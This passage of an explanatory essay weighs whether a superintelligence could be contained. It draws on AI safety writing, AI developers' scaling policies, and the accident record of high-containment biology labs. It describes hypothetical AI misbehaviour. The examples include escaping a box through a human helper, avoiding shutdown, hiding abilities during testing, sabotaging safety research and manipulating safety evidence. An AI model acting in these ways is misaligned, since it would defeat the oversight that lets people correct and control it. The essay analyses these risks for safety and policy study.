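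The proof would work just as well if the routine that harms humans were replaced with one that prints a page. It would then show that no program can always predict whether another program will print something, but unplugging the printer would still prevent printing. Step 3 even depends on isolation, because it assumes that a program with no connection to the outside world can't harm anyone. The paper begins by supposing that people have already contained a superintelligence perfectly, and asks whether experts could then verify that it was safe to release. The theorem is a reason for caution about that decision, and about any filter meant to pass every harmless answer and stop every harmful one, but it has no bearing on whether a facility could physically contain a superintelligence.

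The proof also concerns arbitrary programs, so although no checker can be right about all of them, one could still be right about the program in the building. The paper's example is the busy beaver, the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts. No general method can identify busy beavers. The paper reported that about 40 programs of one small size were still unresolved, but in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved all programs of that size. Alfonseca and colleagues could fairly answer that a superintelligence would be vastly larger, and that deciding whether it is harmful should be harder than counting symbols.

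A checker can also approve only the programs it can prove harmless, which means rejecting many other harmless ones. The theorem does not rule this out, and Tegmark and Omohundro hope to build roughly this kind of checker. According to the paper, such methods work only for highly restricted kinds of program, which would be no use against epidemics, poverty or climate change. This judgement about usefulness may well be right, but the theorem does not establish it. A checker would also need a formal definition of harm, and nobody has a satisfactory one.

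The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* described containment as impossible in principle, but the abstract of the published 2021 version says this only of "total containment". The later version also allows for approximate methods, which could at best make the error rate arbitrarily small but never zero. It points out that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, though it says they probably can't be as relaxed about a superintelligence. If a small error rate is acceptable, the dispute is about engineering again, and the arguments about unforeseen routes and failing barriers matter more than the theorem.

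### Whether anyone would use the box

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) doubt that developers will ever try to hold a superintelligence in a sealed facility. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the question in its title with "They won't."

Yudkowsky and Soares recall that fifteen years earlier, sceptics insisted nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. AI companies now train their models on computers with internet connections, let the models run code, and are connecting them to people's email, photos and calendars. More access makes a product more useful and so more profitable, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a company which held back would lose to a more reckless one. Vinge made a similar point in 1993 about rules built into a machine's mind. He thought that rules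 strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than machines without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

This is hard to dispute as a description of how companies treat today's models, and several companies disclosed containment failures in 2026. It is weaker as a prediction about a superintelligence. A company might be much more careful with a system that frightened it, and governments can impose containment that no business would choose to pay for, as they do with BSL-4 laboratories.

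Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the box would fail even if developers used it. They accept that an AI buried in a dozen metres of concrete would be safe, but it would also be useless. If the AI may talk to one person, Alice, and its owners want it to invent technology beyond anything humans could devise, she will have to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand. The AI can then act in the world through her.

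Alice may follow her instructions perfectly and still build something with a hidden purpose. The argument therefore does not require the AI to persuade her to break a rule, although Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably could. They compare checking the design to examining a machine built by an advanced alien civilisation that has a strong incentive to trick the examiners.

They conclude that using the AI means letting it affect the world, which removes the safety of the box. This is too absolute, because there are many options between sealing the AI in concrete and building whatever it designs. The owners could ask only for mathematical proofs, for example, or ask very few questions. Turchin calculates that if each question carries a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, people could ask 1,000 of them and have about a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster.

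But Turchin made up the one in 10,000 figure to illustrate the point, and he believes that an AI far enough beyond human ability would be unsafe to run even once. Limiting the questions also removes most of the reason for building a superintelligence. The example of Alice is therefore a strong argument against the ambitious uses AI companies have in mind, but a weaker one against a few narrow uses, which might not earn enough to pay for the facility.

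### From containment to a ban

*Control Inversion* (2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, sets a higher standard than containment. Aguirre argues that meaningful human control requires that people can understand the AI, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A sealed facility might provide the boundaries and the shutdown, but it would not make the AI easier to understand.

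In the essay, Aguirre argues that people would lose a contest with something faster and more capable than they are, whatever restrictions they started with, and that companies under competitive pressure will keep handing decisions over to AI. He thinks control would fail even if the AI were perfectly aligned, because of the difference in speed and complexity. He compares the people in charge to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

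As Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well but can't wait weeks for every decision, so they find ways to work around the executive and gradually take over running the company. Clark works at Anthropic, which is building the kind of AI Aguirre warns about, and he found the analogy "quite persuasive".

The analogy shows how people could lose control without any breach, even if the AI were only 50 times faster than they are and had no ill will. Vinge's argument relied on a prisoner that thought a million times faster than its keepers and wanted to leave. The staff of a sealed facility could avoid the executive's position by making the AI wait for their decisions, however long they took. But the superintelligence could then work only as fast as a committee could decide, and its owners would be under constant pressure to let it go faster.

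Aguirre allows that control might be possible through formally verified systems, developed with extreme care and expanded gradually, but says this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. The essay recommends no policy, but *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), published earlier the same year, argues that people should prevent the development of both AGI and superintelligence and build other kinds of AI instead.

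Yudkowsky and Soares also want nobody to build a superintelligence. They think that alignment could work in principle, but their institute, MIRI, expects human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, and calls for an aggressive policy response. Some biologists have reached a similar conclusion about mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules, which they think nobody should create in any laboratory. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI but has not become law, according to Reason (November 2026), in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*

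The case for a ban assumes that containment would fail, that alignment won't be ready in time, and that governments could enforce the ban. Vinge agreed that confinement would fail but thought a ban was hopeless, because the advantages of automation are so great that a country which outlawed it would merely ensure that somebody else got there first. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that much the same competitive pressure will stop companies from boxing their AIs, so their case for a ban requires governments that can resist it. But governments strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could probably also make every developer use a sealed facility. The case for a ban would then depend on whether the facility would work, not on whether developers would choose to use it.

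## The case for containment as one safeguard among several

Some people take a position between the optimists and their opponents and think containment works up to a point. They think a good facility could hold an AI less capable than its guards, and might delay a stronger one long enough to matter. But they don't think anyone should rely on a facility alone to hold a superintelligence. The AI's makers would also have to align it, monitor it and be willing to switch it off.

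How much a container reduces risk depends on the AI inside it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that an AI wants to escape, and that its container would stop half of all such AIs. The container then halves the chance of an escape, from 10 percent to 5 percent. If the same container would stop only one in a hundred superintelligences that want to escape, the chance is 9.9 percent, and nearly all the protection comes from the 90 percent chance that the AI doesn't want to escape.

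Anthropic reasons similarly about its existing models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment running through everything they do is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Sandboxes come later in the argument, alongside weight security, code review and automated monitoring. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that these measures would mitigate a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment and nobody had noticed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, but he does not list a secure building among these factors.

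### Rules borrowed from biology

If the right amount of containment depends on the AI, developers need a scale that matches precautions to danger. Biology already had such a scale in its biosafety levels, and Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on them in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments. In remarks for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic explained why AI needs such a policy when most industries don't by comparing AI to a car industry in which each new model might develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, policies of this kind have since become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

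Rose Hadshar surveyed the biological rules in 2023 and found that many were reactions to particular events. Congress ordered controls on transfers of dangerous agents in 1996, after a former member of the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Congress extended the controls to possession and use after the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people.

Biologists did act in advance once, in the 1970s. They paused research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar in California had considered the risks. The US National Institutes of Health then turned the conference's recommendations into guidelines, which were binding only on researchers it funded. Companies still seem to have followed them more faithfully than universities did, partly because they feared neighbours would picket their laboratories.

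This is encouraging for voluntary AI policies, but rules for AI would probably have to become stricter and more expensive as the models improved. The guidelines for recombinant DNA became looser over time because it turned out to be less risky than biologists had feared.

### What AI rules could copy

In *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) looked for lessons for AI regulation in the Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses and inspects US laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins. They think AI regulation should cover research, as the program does. A laboratory needs a licence before it handles a listed pathogen, and an AI developer could likewise need one before training a high-risk model, since the model might do harm before its release.

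By 2016 the program had suspended or revoked the registrations of about ten organisations. It had about 300 registered at the time. By late 2021 it had also prevented about ten hazardous experiments. These figures show that inspectors found problems and acted on them, but they don't measure how many accidents this prevented.

Canada requires an organisation to assess the risks of its research and plan how to control them before getting a licence. The rule covers newly engineered pathogens as well as listed ones. A similar rule for AI would require a risk assessment before each major training run.

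The US program also requires laboratories to have a plan for accidents, and it investigates serious ones. A similar proposal would have AI companies record and respond to every incident. In 2023 Anthropic promised to exchange information about incidents with other developers once it had ASL-3 models. Sharing this information matters more for AI than for laboratory accidents, because AI companies use similar software and one company's near miss may reveal a flaw they all share.

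The US rules are weakest on unfamiliar dangers. Anderson-Samways and Acharya point out that the program works from a list of pathogens already known to be dangerous, so it doesn't cover those that somebody could engineer to be worse. Even experts disagree about the danger of pathogens that don't exist yet. The rules also don't cover everyone. Hadshar notes that a rich person in the US could legally build a pathogenic flu in a basement, as long as it was for peaceful purposes.

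An expert also told Hadshar that there is often no good evidence that a particular biosafety standard reduces risk. Some standards may increase it. For example, a pathogen with no treatment is more likely to go on the US list, but the extra restrictions may slow the search for a treatment. Restrictions on a sealed AI could cause the same problem if they kept out the researchers trying to align it.

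Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so it has more in common with an engineered pathogen than with Ebola. Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that risk assessment may not be reliable enough for dangers this uncertain. They suggest that governments may also need to slow or pause AI development until assessment improves.

### The AI Safety Levels in 2023

Anthropic's first policy defined three levels and left the rest for later.

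| Level | What puts a model there | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, such as unreliable information about bioweapons | Protect the weights from opportunistic thieves; test for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | A much higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs that the model can replicate itself | Make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states; have experts try to misuse the model before release |
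| ASL-4 | Early guesses only | Undefined |
| ASL-5 and above | Undefined | Undefined |

Anthropic distinguished the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing one. It called the second kind containment risks, which included theft and a model escaping during internal use. But its ASL-3 containment measures mainly addressed theft, because Anthropic thought a model at that level was unlikely to get past even simple security by itself.

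The policy included a way to avoid reaching a level by accident. Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to design tests that gave a warning while the model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test would therefore still be below the dangerous level at the next. If the warning came before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model had already reached the next level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

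Anthropic's guesses about ASL-4 included a model that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Such a model would outdo the best humans in some important areas but not all, so even ASL-4 would have fallen short of superintelligence. The policy's summary table contains only an ellipsis for ASL-5 and above. Anthropic promised to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below.

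### The levels in late 2026

Anthropic dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses AI Safety Levels only to describe the protections on existing models. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid, so the policy now sets out what a developer should be able to argue about the safety of its models once they reach certain thresholds.

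Two of the four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AIs with access to important systems, and the last concerns AI that automates research, especially AI research. An AI company would reach the last threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

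At this last threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development, have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and fund ambitious research on security. It recommends that the whole industry have security roughly equal to Security Level 4, one below the top of RAND's scale. It also warns that by then much of the evidence about safety may come from AIs that could manipulate that evidence.

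Anthropic's policy has no threshold specific to superintelligence. Anthropic intends the research threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, so a superintelligence might arrive some time later. But the policy has no later threshold that would require stricter containment.

Anthropic's promise to pause has also changed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures it has yet to match. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

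Anthropic's reason is that a careful company that stopped on its own might leave the field to careless ones. This is a serious argument, but it makes the scale much less like the biosafety levels. A BSL-4 laboratory can't relax its precautions because a rival's are worse, and in 2023 Anthropic took a similar position on its own models.

### Choosing a level before the AI exists

A graded scale is useful only if people can tell in advance which level they need. Biologists can look up the level for most microbes. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the higher levels of its scale for AI were for systems nobody had built, and compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it".

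The sixfold safety margin was meant to solve this problem, but a year later Anthropic admitted that its methods could not measure the margin with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead, and considered the risk minimal because models' abilities were improving smoothly. By February 2026, Anthropic found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold then in force, and its assessments were more subjective than it wanted.

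The current threshold has been no easier to apply. In its August report, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. The evaluation group METR examined the private version of that report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. People with access to much of the private data were still unsure nearly four months after the date in question.

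Zinner also compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. In October 2026 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

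Acting on forecasts is an improvement because it lets a company prepare before the dangerous model exists. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, some of which Anthropic withheld. A forecast that is off by a few months might be harmless while models improve gradually, but not if research accelerates so much that a model skips a level between two tests.

The alternative is to start with the strictest containment, as biologists do with unfamiliar relatives of deadly viruses, and seal off every new frontier model until its developers have tested it thoroughly. Anthropic recently took a small step in this direction by postponing a model's release and limiting employees' use of it while the company strengthened its safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier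 model to train others.

This approach needs a top containment level strict enough for a superintelligence, which nobody has defined. It also needs tests that the AI can't fool. A virus can't deliberately hide its abilities during testing, but Anthropic warned in 2023 that a misaligned ASL-4 model might know enough to do so. If a superintelligence could do the same, its owners might never have good grounds for moving it to a lower containment level.

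### Who could guard a superintelligence

Even the strictest facility would need guards, and humans may not be good enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has put forward the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which it could take over. He considers this the strongest argument that people can't control a superintelligence by limiting its options.

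The guards would have to notice plans that no human could think of, or even recognise while they were under way, so another superintelligence seems the obvious guard. But the two could take over together if they cooperated. People would have to prevent that, which might be just as difficult as guarding the first one. Negozio's protocol, in which boxed superintelligences check one another's proofs, has the same weakness.

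Carlsmith finds the hypothesis "worryingly plausible" but not obviously true, and doesn't rule out preventing the AIs from cooperating. It is least convincing for a sealed computer that nobody consults, because ordinary people could guard one. It becomes more convincing as the AI does more work in the outside world, because the guards have many more actions to understand.

This is also the situation Carlsmith is most pessimistic about. Humans with only weak AIs to help them probably couldn't block every route to a takeover while a superintelligence did useful work in a complex environment. Carlsmith would therefore be extremely cautious about any safety plan that relied heavily on them to do so.

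Human guards have a better chance of containing AIs of roughly human ability, and Carlsmith thinks pessimism about containment has led researchers to neglect this case. Some of these AIs might be able to speed up safety research a great deal without being able to take over, and Carlsmith thinks it is especially important to slow down at that stage. Containment would then give people more time for safety research, and the contained AIs could help with it. But the AIs might sabotage safety research in particular, and people might not be able to tell good work from bad.

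Carlsmith replaced the essay containing the hypothesis with a newer series in 2025, which keeps the general position. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, an essay in that series, treats limiting an AI's options as one part of preventing rogue behaviour, alongside giving it safe motivations.

### Protecting the world outside

A sealed facility protects people only from the AI inside it. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater examine whether people could instead protect infrastructure from a hostile superintelligence, wherever it came from. They reject the assumption that such an AI would be almost omnipotent, since computation, information theory and physics would still constrain it.

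A RAND report hypothesizes that practical safeguards are feasible and suggests that many existing ones might be enough. These include air gaps, shielded rooms, limits on how much data can pass through a connection, and encryption. The report also recommends requiring several people to act together to bypass a control, because persuasion doesn't always work.

If the proposal worked, it would protect people from an AI that is stolen, has public weights, or obeys a malicious owner, which no facility can do. It would also rely on defences that a developer can't remove, unlike a container, because they surround property other people own, such as power stations.

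Human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet malware reached computers behind an air gap, and encryption doesn't help if someone hands over the key. Requiring several people is better than requiring one, but an argument or threat that works on the first may well work on the others.

The defenders would also have a lot to protect. An AI that wanted to kill many people might use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, poison food or water, or take over power plants and self-driving cars. Securing all of these would take years and require repeated checks, and governments would have to start before most people were convinced of the danger. A superintelligence might also invent a weapon that none of the defences were designed to stop.

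The RAND report is right that a superintelligence would have limits, but it doesn't show that those limits would protect a city's water supply. The same measures are much easier to justify as defenses against human attackers and weaker AIs, which are less likely to find a way around all of them.

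## How well high-containment biological laboratories have worked

Biologists have kept dangerous microbes behind airlocks and filters for decades, leaving a patchy record of how often such barriers fail. A facility for a superintelligence would also depend on staff, procedures and maintenance, and the laboratories show how well these work when what they contain isn't trying to escape.

### The published record

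For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched medical journals, accident databases and online reports in English, Chinese and German. They counted infections among people who worked or studied in laboratories, as well as escapes, in which a mistake or an equipment failure let a pathogen past its containment. An escape was external if the pathogen got beyond the laboratory's outer barrier, and internal if it only got out of a cabinet or similar device.

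They found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes, 12 of them external. These are small numbers for almost 22 years of work around the world, and most of the infections had little to do with high containment. About four-fifths involved pathogens in risk group 2, the second-least dangerous of four groups of microbes. Half came from a single type of *Salmonella*, including 109 cases in one outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories in 38 US states.

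Procedural errors, including poor training, the wrong protective equipment and sniffing a culture in a dish, caused 69 percent of the infections. Most escapes caused no known infections, but one gave 10,528 people brucellosis. In 2019 a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made animal vaccines used expired disinfectant, and its waste gas carried live bacteria into the surrounding area.

The true totals are almost certainly higher, because few countries have a system for collecting reports of laboratory accidents. Canada has one, and its law requires laboratories to use it. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposures among 1,052 licence holders in 2024, which led to one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. Blacksell and colleagues had found only three Canadian infections in their entire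 study period. Most of the people affected in 2024 were technicians, with a median of eight and a half years' experience, so inexperience can't explain all the accidents.

A newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Three extra years can't explain more than twice as many cases, so the count probably depends a great deal on where reviewers look and what they include. The longest list of escapes, in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026), has 70 incidents between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 caused infections in the community and 29 caused deaths. A list like this overstates how often an escape does harm, since an escape that makes nobody ill is much less likely to be listed.

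### What failed in Birmingham, East Asia and Pirbright

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham Medical School in England, caught smallpox. The last natural case had been in Somalia ten months earlier. Parker worked one floor above a laboratory that grew the virus, and she is the last person known to have died of the disease. The laboratory had no biosafety level, because the US manual that defines the levels did not appear until 1984, but smallpox now belongs to risk group 4, the most dangerous group.

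The official inquiry, Shooter (1980), *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, concluded that the virus had most likely travelled through the air in a poorly maintained service duct. Prosecutors then charged the university with breaking safety law. Several experts testified that infection through the air was unlikely, and the court acquitted the university, so nobody is certain which barrier failed. An outbreak of mild smallpox in 1966 had begun with another photographer at the same medical school, and may have been a warning.

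Six people caught SARS from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, according to the 2026 review by Dhawan and colleagues. One was a graduate student in Singapore who was working with West Nile virus in a BSL-3 laboratory and did not know that SARS had contaminated the samples. The student had received too little training, and investigators found poor records and problems with the air filters.

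The Taipei laboratory was BSL-4, the strictest level of containment, but it still relied on staff to follow the rules. A scientist there found a leaking waste bag while hurrying to leave for a conference, and cleaned up the spill without proper disinfection or protective equipment. He then flew to Singapore while infected. Investigators found that staff worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours and had no procedure for reporting incidents.

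In Beijing the SARS virus came from a BSL-3 laboratory, but at least one of the four people infected had never worked there or handled the virus. Official reports suggest that a doctoral student failed to inactivate a sample completely and contaminated a microscope room, where a second student caught the virus. The health ministry had neither verified nor recommended the solution that was supposed to kill it. Incomplete inactivation later led a US military laboratory to send out live anthrax.

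The fault at Pirbright, in the south of England, was in the drains. A government-funded institute and the vaccine company Merial shared the site, which was the only place in Britain permitted to store foot-and-mouth virus. The virus is harmless to nearly all humans but spreads very easily among cattle, sheep and pigs. The site worked at Britain's highest containment level for animal diseases, roughly equivalent to BSL-4 on the separate scale of biosafety levels.

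In the summer of 2007 a damaged pipe between the vaccine plant and the site's treatment works leaked partly treated waste into the ground. Flooding and the tyres of construction vehicles carried contaminated mud towards nearby farms. The outbreak reached eight premises and cost about £200 million, and the authorities culled 1,578 animals. The managers had long known about the damage to the drains but had not repaired it. Each organisation blamed the other, and investigators never established which of them had released the virus.

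The authorities also declared the outbreak over too early. They had missed an infected farm when they eased their checks on farms and lifted the limits on moving livestock. A second cluster appeared in September and included six of the eight infected premises.

### How often the barriers fail

Calculating an escape rate from cases like these requires knowing how many laboratories were operating. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, used US government records for 2004 to 2010. An average of 292 registered laboratories handled dangerous agents over those seven years, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years. In that time, four workers in BSL-3 laboratories caught infections that nobody detected or reported. Klotz and Sylvester count each as an escape because the worker went home infected. Four escapes in 2,044 laboratory-years is about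 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. They think the true figure is higher, because the 292 include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories and all four infections happened at BSL-3.

A rate of 0.2 percent sounds reassuring for one laboratory, but much less so for many of them. If *p* is the chance of a failure in one laboratory in one year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure among *N* laboratories over *Y* years is

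1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *Y*).

If a laboratory has a 0.2 percent chance of failing each year, its chance of failing at least once in 20 years is 1 − 0.998^20, or about 4 percent. For 60 such laboratories over the same period, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.998^1200, or about 91 percent. To bring that down to 10 percent, each laboratory would have to fail no more than about once in 11,000 years on average.

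The same arithmetic is a good reason to hold a superintelligence in only one facility, if at all, rather than let every AI company build its own. Even 4 percent would be far too high if a single failure could be catastrophic.

It is hard to say whether BSL-4 laboratories do better than 0.2 percent. Only three of the 309 infections that Blacksell and colleagues found involved pathogens in risk group 4. Of the 16 escapes, 12 involved risk group 3 and one involved risk group 4. That one was an internal escape, in which staff at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold store in 2014.

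But counting by pathogen misses some failures at the top level. The Taipei laboratory was BSL-4, but SARS is in risk group 3. There are also far fewer BSL-4 laboratories to have accidents: 51 worldwide in 2023, compared with at least several thousand BSL-3 laboratories, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026). If about 40 BSL-4 laboratories were operating in an average year between 2000 and 2021, they accumulated roughly 900 laboratory-years. At a failure rate of 0.2 percent a year, they should have had about two failures. Taipei and Pirbright already make two, so there is no clear sign that BSL-4 laboratories fail less often than others, although there are too few cases to rule it out.

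BSL-4 laboratories do have a better record on consequences. None of the outbreaks of human disease that Blacksell and colleagues list began in one.

### Infection and spread

A worker's infection is a failure of containment, but it becomes a disaster only if the worker infects others. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, US laboratories reported 639 possible releases between 2004 and 2010, 11 of which involved infections. None of the 11 infected workers died or infected anyone else.

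The SARS cases turned out slightly worse. Five of the six people infected in the laboratories gave the virus to nobody, including the 84 contacts traced in Singapore and the 74 traced in the Taiwan case. The sixth, a student in Beijing, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. If one laboratory infection in six spread like this, the 60 laboratories in the example would have about a 33 percent chance of causing at least one outbreak in 20 years, compared with a 91 percent chance of at least one infection.

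A pathogen that spreads before its host feels ill would be harder to stop. Cohen and colleagues simulated a laboratory worker infected with a virus like the original strain of COVID-19, in a network of 1,000 people. Without routine testing, the infection grew into an outbreak of at least 50 cases in 42 percent of simulations. Testing laboratory staff once a week lowered this to between 20 and 30 percent, depending on how good the tests were and how quickly infected people isolated. High-containment laboratories don't normally do such testing.

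Published rates differ enormously, partly because they count different events. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, cites two estimates of the chance that a laboratory accident causes a pandemic. One is by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby, and the other is by Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did such experiments.

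| Event | Estimated frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed exposure of staff | 6.8% per licence per year (Canada, 2024) | Tran and colleagues |
| Undetected or unreported infection of a worker | 0.2% per laboratory per year (US, 2004–2010) | Klotz and Sylvester |
| Release from a high-containment laboratory | 0.3% per laboratory per year (2003–2017) | Klotz, cited by Cohen and colleagues |
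| Pandemic from a BSL-3 laboratory | 0.01–0.1% per laboratory per year | Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Gain-of-Function Research* |
| Pandemic from Fouchier's type of research | Once in 33 billion years | Fouchier, in *Gain-of-Function Research* |

Fouchier started from the same data as Lipsitch and Inglesby, but argued that the special precautions in his experiments made an accident far less likely. He estimated one accident every 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe. This estimate is hard to believe, because the chance that somebody has overlooked a way for the precautions to fail must be far greater than one in 33 billion.

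The US government planned a laboratory for animal diseases in Kansas. Klotz and Sylvester report that the first official assessment put the chance of a foot-and-mouth escape at about 70 percent over 50 years, or 2.4 percent a year. The government then revised the 50-year figure to 0.11 percent. A committee of the National Research Council found that the new estimate relied on unsupported assumptions about how rarely people make mistakes and did not properly account for failures that depend on one another. An AI company that assessed its own facility would have much the same incentive to be optimistic.

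GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less serious than deliberate misuse. But a rare accident can do most of the damage. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared about twenty years earlier returned and spread around the world. The 2026 review by Dhawan and colleagues attributes its return to an accidental release, perhaps from work on a vaccine. One escape like this does more harm than hundreds of infections that stop with the first worker, and an escaped superintelligence might do much more.

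### Mirror life

People have sometimes decided that even a very good laboratory is not safe enough. Australia built its high-containment laboratory at Geelong to diagnose foot-and-mouth disease and make vaccines against it. But a staff member told the National Academies workshop that opposition from farmers and ranchers had kept the virus out of the building.

Biologists have gone further with mirror life, which nobody has made yet. Many molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) says scientists might be able to make mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

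Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria all depend on the shapes of molecules, and might not work on reversed ones. The main technical report, summarised in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, suggests that mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants, and multiply in the environment because their natural enemies could not attack them. According to McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the report also warns that such bacteria could fatally infect humans and drive some species to extinction.

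The report accompanied *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article by 38 scientists (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms, even ones with built-in biological safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that these organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The 38 included scientists who might otherwise have been keen to make them, such as Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who studies the origin of life, and the geneticist Craig Venter, according to *The story of mirror life* (2025).

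Their argument holds even if mirror bacteria are no better than other bacteria at escaping a laboratory. The Biologist notes that almost all biological containment is imperfect, as the accident record confirms. When SARS escaped in Beijing, doctors could isolate the patients, and people's immune systems could fight the virus. These defences might be missing against mirror bacteria. Biologists could build mirror viruses to attack the escaped bacteria, but the report gives this "little realistic prospect" of preventing the harm, as Hanks reported for The Debrief. The failure rate that society tolerates in a laboratory holding Ebola could therefore be intolerable if the same laboratory held mirror life.

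Few people openly support making a mirror organism. In 2025 the synthetic biologist John Glass said pretty much everyone agreed that it was "a very, very bad idea". But *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) also reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. It is hard to decide which research to restrict, because individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines and are not dangerous in the way a living, multiplying cell would be, but research on them might also bring a mirror cell closer. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want a ban, while others would accept heavy restrictions.

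After the article appeared, scientists arranged international meetings, including in Manchester and Singapore, to examine its findings and discuss what to do. Policy has moved slowly since. In their November 2026 guide, Glickstein and colleagues were still explaining the basic facts to policymakers so that discussions of governance could start from a shared understanding.

Mirror life is the closest biological parallel to a superintelligence, because people might be unable to recover from a single escape of either. Mirror life is easier to forgo, though, because researchers can pursue most of the medical benefits with mirror molecules without making a mirror cell, and no company's business depends on making one. AI companies, by contrast, are competing to build more capable systems, and many of the people involved expect enormous benefits.

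### How an AI differs from a pathogen

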